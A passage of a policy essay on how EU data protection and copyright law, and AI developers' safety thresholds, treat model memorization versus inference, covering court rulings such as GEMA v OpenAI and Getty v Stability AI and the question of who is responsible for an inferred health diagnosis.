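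None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission.

### How EU law treats inferred traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In August 2022, the Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that this protection extends to traits a reader can deduce. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. A declaration named the official's spouse or partner, from which readers could work out the official's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data,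 although the declaration did not state anyone's orientation.

A deduction can be health data even if it is uncertain. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though some customers might be buying for someone else. The EDPB likewise writes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. An insurer that asks a model for Marta's probable diagnosis is therefore handling health data about her, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

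EU law as written thus covers inference quite well, but the category of health data may have no clear boundary. If text counts as health data whenever a reader could deduce an illness from it, a growing share of ordinary forum posts, such as complaints about tiredness, could qualify as models get better at such deductions. A forum could hardly treat all of these posts as medical records.

The definition of personal data has a similar problem, because it depends on how much effort identification takes. An agent like the one Lermen and colleagues built can now identify many people for a few dollars each. Text that nobody could realistically have linked to its author in 2020 may therefore count as personal data now, even though the text and the law are the same.

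The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, citing a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that *pseudonymized* data, with names replaced by codes, is personal in some circumstances. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to narrow it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council's presidency removed the new definition from a draft that month (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the existing definition was still in place in October.

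But the Council's text also includes a new rule under which pseudonymized data is not personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people it describes. KIberblick advises companies that buy pseudonymized training data to watch this clause. A recipient that has a capable model with a search tool may struggle to show that it cannot identify anyone.

### Who answers for an inference

The GDPR places most duties on the *controller*, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. An insurer who pastes Marta's posts into a chatbot and asks about her health is a controller and would need a legal ground for doing so. A stalker who asks the same question at home and keeps the answer private might be exempt, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. The Court of Justice reads that exemption narrowly, and the stalker would lose it by publishing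 the diagnosis.

The company that runs the chatbot may also be responsible. The Hamburg authority writes that an organization using another company's model must determine in advance whether that company acts on its behalf, jointly with it or independently. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, an EDPB task force said that a provider can't use its terms of service to make users responsible for complying with the GDPR. If a stalker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no such company is involved.

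Responsibility therefore tends to shift towards users as they supply more of the answer. When a model recites Marta's letter, the developer chose the data and the user may have asked an innocent question. But when it deduces her diagnosis from posts that someone has collected, that person chose both the target and the question. Mireshghallah and Li likewise list innocent users among the people who might see leaked training data, but list only malicious users for inference and for gathering scattered details.

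That second part is too simple. Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes matched a customer across two tables when the user had asked only for ordinary analysis. It would be unfair to blame the analyst for an identification that nobody requested, and only the developer could have trained the model not to make it.

The hardest case is a conclusion the model draws by combining stored facts, such as Marta's membership of a patients' association and the association's entry rule. Nobody wrote down the conclusion, and those who published the two facts may have acted lawfully. The developer is the most reasonable party to hold responsible, because it brought the facts together and can test the model with indirect questions. It can't be expected to foresee every combination, though, so a duty to test and to respond to complaints would be more reasonable than automatic liability.

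### Whether memorization is a copy

Origin matters even more in copyright law than in data protection law. Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, not the facts and ideas themselves. A model that wrote a matching sentence without drawing on the original would not infringe, because it would not have copied it. A plaintiff therefore has to show where the text came from, while a person complaining about an inferred diagnosis under data protection law does not.

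In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The regional court found that the models had memorized the lyrics, because texts of that length and complexity could not have matched by chance. It held that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights hold only numbers, because a user could make the lyrics readable again. The court found that an exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made for analysis, not lasting storage of the works. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than its users.

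In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by bringing in the model. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures.

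| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Song lyrics | Photographs |
| Finding about the weights | They contained the lyrics | They did not store the pictures |
| Legal question | Is memorization a reproduction? | Is the model an imported infringing copy? |
| Result on this point | For GEMA | For Stability AI |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court started from evidence that the model had reproduced particular works, while the London court started from evidence that the model in its case contained none. A British claimant who could show that a model reproduced long passages of a novel would have a different case from Getty's. Neither ruling settles the matter, because both came from courts of first instance, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

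The Munich ruling is harder to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's paper. Both concern text broken into tokens and stored as relationships between numbers, which the court considered a copy and the authority considered only linguistic patterns. Copyright and data protection law use different tests, so both could in theory be right, though it would be odd to hold that the same weights contain a song about a person but no information about that person.

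Memorized text is harder to classify when nobody can realistically extract it word for word, as with most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*. The Munich court did not have to decide whether such text counts as a copy, because simple prompts had produced the lyrics. Such text is a copy if storage alone is enough. If someone must be able to read the text again, only the extractable part counts, and the size of that part will depend on how hard people try to extract it.

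A copy in the weights also does not show how much the author has lost. Cooper separates memorization and extraction from *market substitution*, where people use a copy instead of buying the original. A short song lyric is much easier to replace than a novel, since one correct answer from a chatbot supplies the whole lyric.

### Why safety thresholds mostly ignore origin

AI companies' safety frameworks describe dangerous levels of capability and the protections each level requires, but rarely mention where a capability comes from. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological or similar weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold at models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools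 available in 2021 offered.

The EU takes a similar approach in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and focuses on whether a model makes attacks easier or potentially more damaging. A model that recites a manual and one that works out the same instructions would fall into the same category. Under the copyright chapter, by contrast, companies commit to preventing their models from reproducing protected training content in their outputs, so the rule depends partly on where the text came from.

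Whether a capability comes from memorization or reasoning can still indirectly affect whether a model reaches a safety threshold, because the framework compares the model's help with what existing tools provide. A model that recites a page anyone can find with a search engine adds little, while one that explains the page, finds its errors and adapts it to the user's equipment may add a lot. The framework measures this added help regardless of how the model produced it.

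Anthropic's current thresholds come closest to the distinction between memorization and reasoning. The company has a lower threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests would detect a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

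A weapon is "non-novel" if the world already knows about it, whether or not the model has memorized how to make it. A model can therefore help with a known weapon through either memorization or reasoning. It might recite a published method, but it might also rebuild a step that the developer had filtered out or diagnose why a user's experiment failed. A model that designed a novel weapon would have had to go beyond what it stored, because no training document can describe a weapon that nobody has conceived.

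A developer whose model had reached only the lower threshold might conclude that filtering out the known methods would bring the model back below it, but the threshold does not indicate whether the model could still derive those methods on its own.

### Should policy take origin into account?

The simplest argument against treating memorization and reasoning differently is that the people affected don't care which one the model used. Marta's employer learns the same diagnosis whether the model recites it from a letter or deduces it correctly, and an attacker will use whatever works. A rule that treated one more leniently would leave some victims with less protection for the same harm.

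Another reason is that outside evaluators can seldom establish where a capability comes from. If protections depended on proof of origin, they would come late or not at all. Developers would also have an incentive to choose the more convenient explanation. One could dismiss a dangerous answer as recited public text, and another could claim that its training-data filter had kept the model from ever seeing the facts.

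Those who want policy to consider a capability's origin can reply that the same danger needs different remedies depending on whether it comes from memorization or reasoning. A regulator who ignores this may order a developer to delete data and then find that the model can still do everything it did before. The responsible party can also differ, since it was a developer who trained on Marta's letter but a user who collected her posts.

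Whether a capability comes from memorization or reasoning also affects how quickly the danger may grow. A model that has memorized a whole manual can't memorize it any better, but a capability that requires a chain of inferences can improve very fast, because small gains at each step multiply. With 20 independent steps, raising a model's accuracy on each from 90% to 99% raises its chance of getting them all right from about 12% to about 82%. A test result showing that the weaker model was unreliable would therefore be a poor guide to its successor's performance. Larger models also memorize more, but they can only memorize what somebody has written.

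These two sets of arguments mostly apply to different decisions. The first is persuasive about when protection is needed, and supports thresholds based on what a model enables. The second is persuasive about which protection to choose and how soon to test again. The EU's code already allows for this, because its safety chapter lists filtering the training data and monitoring inputs and outputs as separate measures a developer can choose from.

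| Origin of the answer | Response for Marta | Response for the hazardous manual | Who is best placed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored word for word | Remove every copy before the next training run and block the text until then | Filter the manual out of the training data | The developer |
| Fact stored in any wording | Find and remove every statement of the fact | Filter the subject, at some cost to neighbouring science | The developer |
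| Conclusion from stored facts | Test with indirect questions and remove the facts about her that support it | Monitor reasoning and answers, since the premises are ordinary science | The developer and the company running the model |
| Conclusion from supplied material | Enforce the law against the user and limit bulk collection of posts | Monitor requests and restrict access to the strongest models | The user, the company running the model and the sites that hold the material |

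Developers of open-weight models cannot use responses that rely on monitoring, so they have to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Often nobody will know which row applies. Safety regulators could then require developers to produce evidence for their claims about a capability's origin, as the EDPB's opinion requires of companies that call their models anonymous. A developer who wanted credit for filtering would have to show that the filtered model fails the dangerous tasks, even when testers ask indirectly. Otherwise, the developer would have to protect against both memorization and reasoning.
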